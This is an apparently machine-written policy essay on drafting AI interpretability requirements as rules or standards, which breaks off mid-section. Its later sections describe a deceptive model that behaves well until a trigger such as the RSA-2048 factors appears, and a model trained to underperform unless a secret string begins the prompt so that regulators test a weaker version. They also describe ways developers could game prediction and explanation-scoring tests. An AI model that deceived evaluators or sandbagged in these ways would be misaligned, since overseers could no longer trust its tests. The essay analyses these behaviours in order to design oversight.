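# Rules and Standards in Writing Interpretability Requirements for AI

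## What are rules and standards, and what would an interpretability requirement demand?

An understanding requirement is a demand, in a law or a company's own policy, that an AI model's developer show how or why the model behaves as it does. A drafter could write: "The developer must sufficiently understand the model before releasing it." Or, with illustrative numbers, the drafter could write: "The developer must not release the model unless outside auditors, working from its internal computation, find at least eight of ten flaws that a separate team has hidden in a copy of it." The two clauses have the same aim but differ in when somebody works out what the developer has to do.

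The drafter does that work in advance with the numerical clause, while the open clause leaves it to a regulator or judge, who examines a particular model after the developer has acted. Lawyers call the numerical kind of clause a rule and the open kind a standard. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats this timing as the only difference between them. For example, a rule about water pollution lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a later proceeding to decide which substances qualify. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply.

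The terms "rule" and "standard" are used inconsistently. Kaplow notes that most dictionaries define each in terms of the other. Engineers use "technical standards" to mean the specifications that bodies such as ISO publish, which can be full of rules in the lawyer's sense. Writers on AI regulation often say "principle" where Kaplow would say "standard". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast the principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with one named training method. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and hold that the right place on it differs between requirements.

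Kaplow also thinks rules and standards differ by degree, and the wording alone doesn't determine how rule-like a law is. If everyone knows that the adjudicator (whoever decides whether a party has complied) will rely on a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost exactly like a list of banned chemicals. Similarly, if every developer knew that the regulator would accept one published audit procedure as proof of "sufficient" understanding, that open clause would work much like a rule. Precedent has a similar effect, because once a court has ruled that certain evidence was not enough, the next developer knows more about what the standard requires.

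### Open texture

Even the numerical clause leaves something to decide later, as every clause must. Hart explains why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not count as one. The people who wrote the rule had decided to give up cars for the sake of quiet, but they never thought about toys. Whoever applies the rule to the toy therefore has to choose between some quiet and some children's fun.

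Hart gives two reasons why a word in a rule is uncertain at its edges, which he calls its open texture. Legislators do not know what combinations of facts the future will bring, so they have not fully settled what they want. A drafter can try to remove the uncertainty by freezing a definition, so that anything with wheels and a motor always counts as a vehicle. Hart objects that this decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve, and will prohibit some things the drafter would have allowed.

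Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that open texture differs from vagueness, though people often treat them as synonyms. A rule that drivers must switch their lights on after dark is vague about dusk, and its author knows this when writing it. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise word will become vague when something unforeseen happens. Schauer borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes, which no extra drafting would have prepared anyone for.

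Schauer adds that some legal phrases may be vague throughout, with no clear cases. He mentions a Montana law that required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". Hart, however, says that even a duty to charge a "fair rate" has obvious violations at the extremes, though the cases that come up tend to fall in between. "Sufficiently understand" seems closer to Hart's example. A developer that has run no tests and never looked inside its model plainly fails, but nearly all real developers will be somewhere in the wide middle.

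A rule can also give a bad result when its wording is clear. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, imagined a station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. A tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train clearly breaks the rule, but applying it would be silly. Fuller wanted judges to read every rule in light of its purpose. Schauer answers that a legal system may reasonably tolerate some silly outcomes to keep officials from rewriting rules whenever they think they know better.

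The numerical clause about hidden flaws has open texture, meaning that its terms don't settle every case. It is unclear what counts as "the model" if the developer sells a team of models that pass work to one another. It is also unclear whether auditors work "from its internal computation" if they spot a flaw in conversation with the model and only afterwards confirm it inside. Even where the terms are clear, a developer can comply without the clause achieving its purpose. If the auditors find all ten planted flaws, the developer has complied, even if the model has an eleventh flaw that training produced by accident and nobody noticed.

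### Precision, complexity and legal force

People arguing about how to word a requirement tend to conflate three properties: how precise the text is, how complicated it is, and whether it is binding.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) distinguishes precision from simplicity using three possible rules for retiring airline pilots. The first grounds every pilot at sixty. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third grounds pilots according to tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is precise and simple. The tables are also precise, but a pilot might need an afternoon to work through them. The "unreasonable risk" rule is short and easy to remember, but Diver doubts that it is any easier to use than the tables, since judging the risk properly may take as many separate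 inquiries.

He also tests how well each version fits its purpose, since a precise rule can still fit badly. A ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be clear but absurd. The age limit is far more sensible, but it still grounds many safe pilots (lawyers would call this over-inclusive) and may leave some dangerous ones in the air (under-inclusive). A numerical interpretability test could likewise make it easy to see who passed while measuring the wrong thing.

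Kaplow uses "precision" to mean the amount of detail in a law, which is closer to what most people call complexity. He points out that rules can draw finer distinctions than standards do in practice, because judges and juries have limited time. Lawyers often assume the opposite, since a judge applying a standard can in theory consider everything. But a tax code draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to name a fair tax payment.

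Legal force is a separate matter from precision. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) sort international agreements by obligation (whether they are binding), precision (whether they are unambiguous) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them). They find examples of nearly every combination. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise, but its signatories stated that it was not legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were general exhortations. The Montreal Protocol added detailed duties two years later.

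A company could put the eight-out-of-ten test into its safety framework, the published policy that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks, and the test might still not be legally binding. A legislature could enact a "sufficiently understand" standard and attach heavy fines. This vague law would not necessarily be weaker than the company's precise test. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is very imprecise, but Abbott and colleagues consider it effective because courts have spent decades working out what it requires. They warn that without an adjudicator such as a court, the people whom a vague norm should restrain usually end up interpreting it themselves.

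A precise rule isn't necessarily stricter than a vague standard, either. If drivers normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten below normal, the vague instruction slows them down more than a 55-mile-an-hour limit would.

### What there is to understand

Most manufacturers would meet a duty to understand their own products without trying. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote the code for tipping. Developers of generative AI models instead choose the general layout of a neural network, the data, and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Nobody writes the steps by which the finished network summarises a financial report, and anyone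 who inspects the network finds billions of numbers.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers. Early work on image models looked at single neurons, the small units that make up a network. Some had a function that a person could identify, such as a "car detector" that responded when "wheel detectors" fired below the body of a car. Language models were harder to interpret, and Amodei reports that most of the neurons his colleagues examined responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They called this superposition. On their account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many combinations.

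A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling the combinations apart. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Write $x$ for the list of neuron activities at one point in the model. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In a common version, training minimises

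$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The squared error penalises a bad copy, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $f$ penalises using many of them at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each entry in $f$ is a feature, and with luck it matches something a person can name. One that Amodei mentions stood for hedging or hesitating.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behavior changes, which is better evidence of what the feature does than a plausible label. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a group of features that work together in steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

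Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic found about three per cent of them at most. But the billion is a guess, and nobody has a full list of any model's features. If developers were required to explain ninety per cent of a model's features, there would be no known total from which to calculate the percentage.

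Most checks on AI models do not require interpretability. In behavioural testing, the tester gives the model inputs and judges the outputs. This is useful and companies do a lot of it, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Amodei points out that testers find jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by stumbling on them. Deception is even harder to detect this way, because a deceptive model would give reassuring outputs. He compares relying on outward behaviour to detect deception with asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

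The evidence that inspecting a model's internals works better was weaker than the argument for it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately built a flaw into a model and several other teams had to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game, though "planted-flaw audit" is plainer, and the numerical clause above is based on the idea. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that teams without the tools would have failed.

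The phrase "sufficiently understand" leaves it unclear whether extensive behavioural testing would count. Drafters who want developers to look inside the model will have to write that into the requirement.

### Explaining a decision and understanding a model

The word "interpretability" has a second ambiguity, because it can refer to two reasonable but very different demands. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to be able to explain their decisions. He also wants interpretability to reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power.

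An applicant whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants an explanation of one past decision. The explanation should be short, in ordinary language and true of that case, such as "your income was too low for the loan", so that the applicant can dispute it or act on it. A regulator worried about dangerous behaviour wants to know what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. This requires a general claim about the model, and only specialists may be able to follow the evidence for it.

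Explaining a particular output and establishing how a model tends to behave are different tasks, and researchers can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. They can trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin and learn nothing about what it would do with access to a bank's payment system. They can also have excellent grounds for believing that a model has no tendency to deceive, yet be unable to tell an applicant why a loan was denied. So a law that borrowed its wording from lending rules could lead developers to produce many accurate explanations without reducing the larger danger.

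Amodei opposed a legal mandate when he wrote the essay. He argued that the science was so young that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do", and he preferred that governments make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Such a mandate would bind the company he runs, so he is hardly neutral, but the difficulty is real. Whoever drafts the requirement would have to decide what kind of understanding to require, of what, on what evidence, and how much of this to specify in numbers.

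Someone must also decide whether a developer has met the requirement. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a pass. Outside auditors, regulators and courts have less at stake, but they usually have less access and expertise.

A requirement may also be loosened once it becomes hard to meet. Abbott and colleagues cite the withdrawal clause of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which lets a state leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A developer that wrote its own promise and judges its own compliance may not even need such a clause, because it can edit the document.

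## When does a precise rule work better than an open standard?

Before a numerical clause takes effect, its drafter has to work out which flaws to plant, how many of them auditors must find, and whether auditors who find planted flaws would also find real ones. The drafter can avoid this work by writing "sufficiently understand" instead, but then every developer has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what the regulator will accept, and the regulator has to decide what counts as sufficient for each model.

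Kaplow (1992) weighs the extra work of writing a rule against the extra work of applying a standard, which falls both on people deciding how to act and on the adjudicators who later judge them. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will have to apply the law. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains that lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once for all later disputes, while adjudicators applying a standard must repeatedly match the same facts to the same legal consequences. A numerical speed limit is worth writing because police apply it constantly, but if a kind of dispute comes up once a decade, it makes more sense to let a judge decide it under a standard.

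Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out cheaply what it requires. Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* sets out this part of the model case by case. If nobody looks up the law before acting, the legislature need only compare the cost of writing the rule with the cost of a court hearing multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If everyone takes legal advice under either form of law, the legislature must also count the cost of that advice. Rules have a further advantage when people would look up a rule but wouldn't pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply a standard, because the rule then changes how careful they are. Large AI developers would take advice either way, so an understanding requirement would probably gain less from this advantage than a speed limit does.

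### A worked example

The main considerations fit into a short formula. Let $R$ be the cost of writing a rule, and $n$ the number of decisions that people make under it before it goes stale. Let $d$ be the saving on each decision compared with a standard, and $e$ the added cost, per decision, of the rule's errors. The rule pays when

$$n(d-e) > R$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each release four major models a year, so a regulator faces twenty decisions a year. Designing and validating a planted-flaw test costs $6 million. The test saves $200,000 per model in legal advice and staff time, but it also leads to some mistakes that a regulator with an open standard would have avoided, at an average cost of $50,000 per model. If the test stays useful for three years, $n$ is 60 and the net saving is 60 × $150,000, or $9 million. That is more than the $6 million cost of the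 test, so the rule is worth writing.

Now suppose that interpretability methods change so quickly that the test is out of date after a year. Then $n$ falls to 20 and the saving falls to $3 million, which is half of what the test cost. The errors would probably get worse too, because auditors would spend part of that year applying a test designed for older models. If $e$ rises to $150,000, the saving is only $1 million. Once $e$ exceeds $d$, the rule loses money on every decision.

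The regulator could rewrite the test each year. Later versions might cost less because the staff would have learned from the first one, but at the original error costs, each rewrite would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $3 million. Diver adds that an unsuitable rule continues to do harm while officials amend it.

A standard adapts better than a rule when circumstances change. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting the device becomes wrong when the price falls, whereas a duty to take cost-justified precautions would then require it. Similarly, a duty of "sufficient" understanding could take account of a better interpretability method as soon as someone published it.

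Banks refuse loans every day, so a rule about what they must tell applicants applies to far more decisions than a rule about releasing the most powerful AI models.

### The cost of errors

Estimating $e$ is the hardest part. A rule can be under-inclusive and over-inclusive at once. Korobkin illustrates under-inclusiveness with a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. The ban allows a selfish neighbour to play a stereo at 99 decibels next to an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep, even if closing the window would be easy. It may even make things worse if people who used to be quieter start playing music right up to the limit. His example of over-inclusiveness is a rule that requires every manufacturer to fit a certain safety device, even on products whose design makes it useless.

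A planted-flaw test could go wrong in both ways. Developers might stop improving their tools once auditors reliably found eight flaws out of ten. A developer might also fail the test despite having good evidence of another kind, because the auditors' tools did not work on its unusual model.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park covers biodegradable scraps that would do no harm, but picnickers can easily take them home. Diver expects sensible lawmakers to choose more flexible or more intricate laws when mistakes are very serious, and he cites the US Supreme Court's concern about rigid death penalty statutes. Releasing a dangerous model could be such a mistake. If the test in the example would miss just one model, out of the sixty, that could cause billions of dollars of damage, an average error cost of $50,000 would be far too low.

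This does not automatically favour a standard, because adjudicators make mistakes too. Diver describes added precision as swapping errors in applying the law for errors in specifying it, and $e$ is only the difference between the two kinds of error. If the regulator applying the standard is easy to fool, $e$ could be negative, and even an expensive, short-lived rule might be worth having.

Posner doubts that legislators can do calculations like this. They would have to estimate the costs of writing the rule, enforcing a standard and getting legal advice, as well as the chance of accidents under the rule and under the standard. Studying these things costs money, so they would first have to calculate whether a study was worthwhile, which would itself require study, and so on. A legislature that had held enough hearings to know every figure would also know what the rule should require, so it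 might as well write the rule. Posner argues that in practice legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law.

He accepts that a model can be useful for drawing attention to things nobody can measure precisely, and that seems the right way to use this one. To estimate $e$ for a planted-flaw test, a regulator would need to know how often AI models that pass turn out to be dangerous, and a regulator who knew that would have nearly finished designing the test. But it is often clear without figures whether conditions favor a rule or a standard. Having few decisions to govern and a fast-changing science both count against a detailed rule. Posner's point about imitation is more worrying, because the existing laws a drafter is most likely to copy deal with explaining individual decisions.

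### What makes a rule a good one

Diver names three qualities a rule should have. It is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone concerned shares. It is accessible if people can apply it easily. It is congruent if applying it produces the results its author wanted. His pilot retirement rules show how hard it is to get all three, because the age limit is not very congruent and the medical tables are not very accessible.

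Adding exceptions does not solve the problem. A drafter who wanted to let fit pilots over sixty keep flying could exempt those who are "reasonably healthy", which is vague. He could exempt those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which is precise but has little to do with flying. Or he could go back to the tables. Listing the factors that make a risk "unreasonable" without defining or weighting them also helps little. A clause requiring developers to consider "feature coverage, causal experiments and audit results" would have the same weakness.

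Diver suggests measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The rule is more transparent the more they agree with one another, more congruent the more their answers match those its author intended, and more accessible the less time they take. He considers these expensive and imperfect proxies, but a regulator could try something similar before enacting an understanding requirement. It could show ten auditors the same evidence about the same model and ask whether it was sufficient. If they split five to five, developers could hardly be expected to know what the law required. If all ten said yes about a model in which somebody had hidden a serious flaw, the requirement would be clear but would not serve its purpose.

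Diver also observes that lawmakers tend to write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting acts. Officials use licensing criteria mainly to predict future conduct, often in complicated situations where a simple test would produce many errors. A requirement to understand a model before releasing it works much like a licence, so his analysis offers a reasonable argument for leaving it fairly open. He makes an exception for cases such as driving licences, where officials handle many applications and no single one matters much to society.

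He also gives a less respectable reason for vagueness, which is that the members of a large legislature can agree on "unreasonable risk" more easily than on a number, because the phrase leaves more undecided. He expects precision to be especially useful when people can easily conceal violations, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A developer can easily conceal how little it knows about its model from anyone who lacks access to it, which favours a rule.

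### How developers and judges would behave

Kaplow's analysis assumes that people respond rationally to the law. Korobkin asks what happens if they don't. In one set of experiments, researchers gave people the facts behind a lawsuit and asked them to play one side. Participants thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, and vague laws are easy for people to interpret in their own favour.

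Economists usually expect cautious people to over-comply with a standard. Someone who must drive at a "reasonable" speed and is nervous about fines will drive slower than necessary. Self-serving bias works in the opposite direction, because most drivers believe their own driving is reasonable. A developer that had spent a year studying its model might sincerely consider its evidence sufficient, and a regulator might just as sincerely disagree. Each side would expect to win in court, so they would be less likely to settle.

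People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and Korobkin thinks this hindsight bias may lead judges to apply standards too harshly. This would be a particular danger when a court has to decide, after a model has caused harm, whether its developer understood it well enough. A regulator who decides before release has no accident to look back on, but may be too lenient for the same reason.

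Rational developers would cause a different problem. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyse a regulator who does not know how much compliance costs. Their example is a requirement for banks to hold more equity capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. High capital makes the banking system safer, a benefit to others that can be written as $b$. It costs a bank either a low amount $c_L$ or a high amount $c_H$, where

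$$0 < c_L < b < c_H$$

The regulator wants a bank to hold a lot of capital only if the bank's cost is low, but only the bank knows its cost. The regulator must also set one requirement for all banks, for legal and political reasons.

If the regulator writes a rule, he has to guess the banks' costs from public information. If he announces a standard, such as a duty to take "due care", the banks act first, and he can infer their costs from how much capital they choose to hold before he fixes the requirement. This can work well when there are many small banks, because no single bank can do much to change his conclusions. Some banks will guess wrong and have to pay for adjustments, but the better requirement is often worth that expense. The more uncertain the regulator is about costs at the start, the more he gains by waiting.

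A single large bank, however, has a reason to start with low capital. Suppose, again with invented figures, that high capital is worth 10 to the public and costs the bank 6 to provide at the start but 12 later. If the bank starts with low capital, then by the time the regulator decides, requiring high capital would cost 12 for a benefit of 10, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits won't require it. If he had announced a firm rule at the outset, the bank would have spent 6 and the public would have gained 10.

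This result is theoretical, not evidence of how real banks behave, but developers of the most advanced AI seem uncomfortably similar to the large bank. There are few of them, and outsiders don't know how much it would cost them to understand their models better. Late changes are probably expensive too, since a developer whose model fails the requirement may have to train another. A developer could do little interpretability work, say that more was impractical, and expect the regulator to give way.

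A rule prevents this only if the regulator will enforce it. Kotowski and colleagues assume that he will, even against a bank that has ignored it, because a regulator who backs down from an announced rule may face consequences. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework may face very few consequences for backing down, which makes precise wording less useful in such a framework than in a law.

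### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues consider the choice between rules and standards for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They recommend that lawmakers start mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as good practices emerge. They think some requirements can already be specific, such as those on which categories of information developers must report about their models.

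Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practices, so developers would not be left to interpret the principles alone. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Independent organisations would test the models and check whether developers were following their own policies.

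Regulation sometimes becomes less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially had more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators do not start with that advantage.

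The recommendation rests on seven assumptions about frontier AI in general. Interpretability comes up only briefly, as a technique that might eventually help assess how easily people could misuse a model and whether safeguards against misuse work. It is therefore unclear how well the assumptions hold for an understanding requirement.

Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. Both assumptions clearly hold for interpretability, which is, if anything, less mature than most of the practices they discuss. Researchers don't have a full list of any model's features, so they can hardly say which ones would predict dangerous behaviour.

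Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers, pay high salaries and can give their staff unrestricted access to models. This is less obviously true of interpretability. Amodei calls it a natural fit for academics and independent researchers, because much of the work resembles basic science and doesn't need enormous computing power. But he also says that the field needs many more of them. Outsiders also usually cannot examine the internals of a company's best model. If outsiders could innovate as well as developers, the case for rules would be stronger, because a rigid rule would discourage a smaller share of the research. But Schuett and colleagues would also prefer rules only if adequate safety measures already existed, and interpretability doesn't have such measures.

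Their fourth assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They admit that this could support either approach, because companies may interpret principles to suit themselves but may also exploit loopholes in rules, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. For interpretability, the incentives are mixed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. This gives a company a reason to get better at explaining outputs, but much less reason to look for evidence that would delay a profitable release.

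Frontier developers do seem able to handle legal uncertainty. They have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars, so a vague law is unlikely to ruin them. But Kotowski and colleagues give a reason to worry that a developer large enough to live with a vague standard may also be able to influence what it comes to mean.

The case for an understanding standard depends mainly on the last two assumptions, which concern regulators. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, but are still better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They say that regulators have, or will soon have, some of the expertise needed to review a safety case, and can consult independent experts when they lack it. This has some merit, because people who couldn't design a bridge can often follow an engineer's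 argument that one is safe and notice when a step is missing.

For interpretability, the assumption that judging evidence is easier than writing a rule seems about half true. A competent reviewer can often tell that evidence is bad. If a developer has labelled a feature "deception" but has never checked whether amplifying it makes the model deceive people, the reviewer can object without a general theory of how much understanding is enough. Telling that evidence is good enough is much harder. The reviewer would need to know how much of the model the evidence leaves unexplained and whether anything dangerous could be in that part, and anyone who could establish that would already know most of what a rule should contain. Schuett and colleagues do not test the assumption, and for interpretability the two tasks may be closer in difficulty than they suppose.

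A regulator who could recognise bad evidence but not sufficient evidence would have to either refuse every model or approve every model whose evidence had no obvious defect. With a large company waiting to release its product, he would probably approve. This would be better than no review, since it would catch careless developers, but most people would expect much more from a law that required "sufficient understanding".

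### Amodei's case against a mandate

In 2025 Amodei objected that it was unclear what a law should require, though in the same essay he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, a government that waited for the method to mature would pass its law after the systems had arrived.

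He preferred to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability, which would let them learn from one another and let everyone see which of them were behaving more responsibly. This duty has advantages on the cost analysis, because a legislature can say fairly precisely what a company must publish without knowing which methods work, and the reports would help regulators write better requirements later. But a developer could comply fully by reporting that it had done no interpretability work.

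Another reply is that only a rule needs a settled method. Legislators who require "sufficient" understanding don't have to know which tests will exist in three years, because the adjudicator can consider whatever methods are available when the developer releases its model. Similarly, lawmakers can require cost-justified safety precautions without listing the devices that qualify. Amodei's uncertainty is therefore a good argument against writing a detailed test into law, but a much weaker one against passing any law.

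This reply holds only if the adjudicator is competent, though. An expert with the model and the evidence in front of him might be able to tell whether the developer understands the model, even if nobody could have written the test in advance. An open standard would work in that case. But if the science is too immature for even an expert to tell, he will have little to go on except how far he trusts the developer.

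## Could a rule set a measurable test of understanding?

A rule could spare the adjudicator that problem by fixing a test in advance. The developer would take the test, compare its score with the threshold set in law, and know whether it could release the model. This helps only if the test measures understanding and a developer that understands very little can't find another way to pass.

A legislature could use roughly four kinds of test. It could require developers to predict what their model will do, submit an explanation that scores highly enough, show that auditors can find deliberately planted flaws, or use a particular interpretability technique.

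### Predicting the next word

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed requiring developers to forecast these probabilities. The government would supply hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for each attempt, and the developer would make its forecasts without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", it might forecast a 4 per cent chance of "unlocked" and a 1.5 per cent chance of "achieved". The developer could use other AIs to help only if it could predict those AIs equally well.

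The developer passes if its average error is within a fixed tolerance. Turner specifies an error in log-probabilities but gives no formula. One natural choice is to write $p_i(t)$ for the probability that the model gives token $t$ after prompt $i$, and $q_i(t)$ for the developer's forecast, and to require

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t p_i(t)\ln\frac{p_i(t)}{q_i(t)}\le\varepsilon$$

The inner sum is zero for a perfect forecast and grows as the developer underestimates the probability of tokens the model is likely to produce.

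This is a proper rule, because two officials with the same forecasts would reach the same verdict. It also doesn't depend on any theory of what makes AI dangerous or on any research method. Turner also liked the incentives. A developer that made its model less predictable would find approval harder to get, and a developer that claimed to have changed an approved model only slightly would have to prove it by predicting the new version.

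The average can hide large errors on a few prompts, though. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and there are 300 prompts. A developer whose error is 0.07 on 297 of them and 3 on the other three has an average just below 0.1, so it passes. A developer would get an error of 3 if it gave a 5 per cent chance to something the model was all but certain to say. Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent, but that requires knowing which prompts are important.

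He also admitted that the test might be far too strict. He thought even a two-layer model with 6.3 million adjustable numbers was probably out of reach without serious effort, and commercial models have billions. The government could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it later, but a looser tolerance makes it more likely that crude statistics about language would be enough to pass.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had already raised this problem. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he argued that evaluators should examine how well developers understand their models, but he doubted that prediction was a good way to measure it. Models learn largely by imitating web text, so studying that text would be a good way to predict their behavior. Someone could also train a similar model and watch what it did, which might give excellent forecasts without any understanding.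 Turner's restriction on helper AIs covers training a similar model but not studying web text.

Hubinger was more worried about a model that behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In the discussion under Turner's proposal, he imagined a very capable AI that predicts web text only because doing so serves its own goal for now. The developer could forecast its outputs by assuming that it was an excellent predictor of web text. The forecasts would be right until the AI reached a situation where it could defect.

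Testers may be unable to create that situation. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano involving RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knew how to find the primes, though anyone given them could check them by multiplication. A model could behave perfectly until a prompt contained the two primes and then misbehave, and no tester would be able to write that prompt.

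Turner doubted that training would produce anything like this. He thought that sufficiently precise forecasts would force people to work out part of what was happening inside the model. But he accepted that many different algorithms might fit a couple of hundred forecasts, and in June 2023 he stopped claiming that passing would be sufficient for release. In March 2024 he withdrew the proposal, saying he had realised that he did not believe in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. His disbelief does not help a drafter who worries about deception, because Hubinger's objection is strongest in that case.

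Other commenters looked for ways to cheat. Their best idea copies Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an emissions test. A developer could train its model to be very stupid unless the prompt began with a secret string of characters. The government wouldn't know the string, so it would test the stupid version, which is easy to predict, while customers got the clever one. Turner said this idea concerned him.

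Another commenter suggested training the model to rely more on simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, then using a table of those statistics to make the forecasts. Turner thought this would damage the model too much to be worthwhile. A third commenter pointed out that a developer close to passing could tune its model to be predictable on the sort of prompts the government was likely to use, without making it more predictable elsewhere. A fourth noted that a developer would pass even if it correctly predicted that its model would do something terrible.

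Some of these tricks are easier to block than others. For instance, the government could test the exact system that customers use and punish anyone who hid a trigger. But it would then depend on inspectors and fraud law to keep the score meaningful.

A less demanding test would cover behaviour instead of exact probabilities. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for research in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which misled the model. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

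In the test, a predictor (in the main experiments another AI, Claude Opus 4.8) sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The researchers know the answer because they have run the edited prompt many times. They then measure whether the predictor does better with an interpretability tool than with the conversation alone. They tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, on two models, and none of them helped.

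Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer these questions about their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. In another experiment, a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model predicted its own. So a developer could probably do well on such a test by training on many examples of behaviour, much as Hubinger feared, without ever looking inside the model.

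### Scoring an explanation

A rule could instead require the developer to submit an explanation of its model and show that the explanation accounts for most of what the model does. Researchers often measure this as the share of performance recovered. They disrupt everything that the explanation leaves out and see how much of the model's ability survives. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's error on a task, $L_R$ its error when all the relevant parts carry random information, and $L_E$ its error when only the parts named in the explanation work normally. Then

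$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_R-L_E}{L_R-L_0}$$

If the three errors are 2.0, 4.0 and 2.2, the explanation recovers 1.8 out of a possible 2.0, or 90 per cent. A legislature could set the pass mark at 90 per cent.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is a more careful version. The researcher first explains a behaviour by stating which parts of the model matter for it and what information each part carries. The researcher then replaces the model's internal activity with activity recorded on other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the model still performs well, the explanation passes the test.

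Hubinger's main objection is that, as he understands the method, it would accept the explanation that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. This explanation implies that every swap might matter, so the procedure makes none and the model runs as usual. A developer that knew nothing about its model could therefore score 100 per cent.

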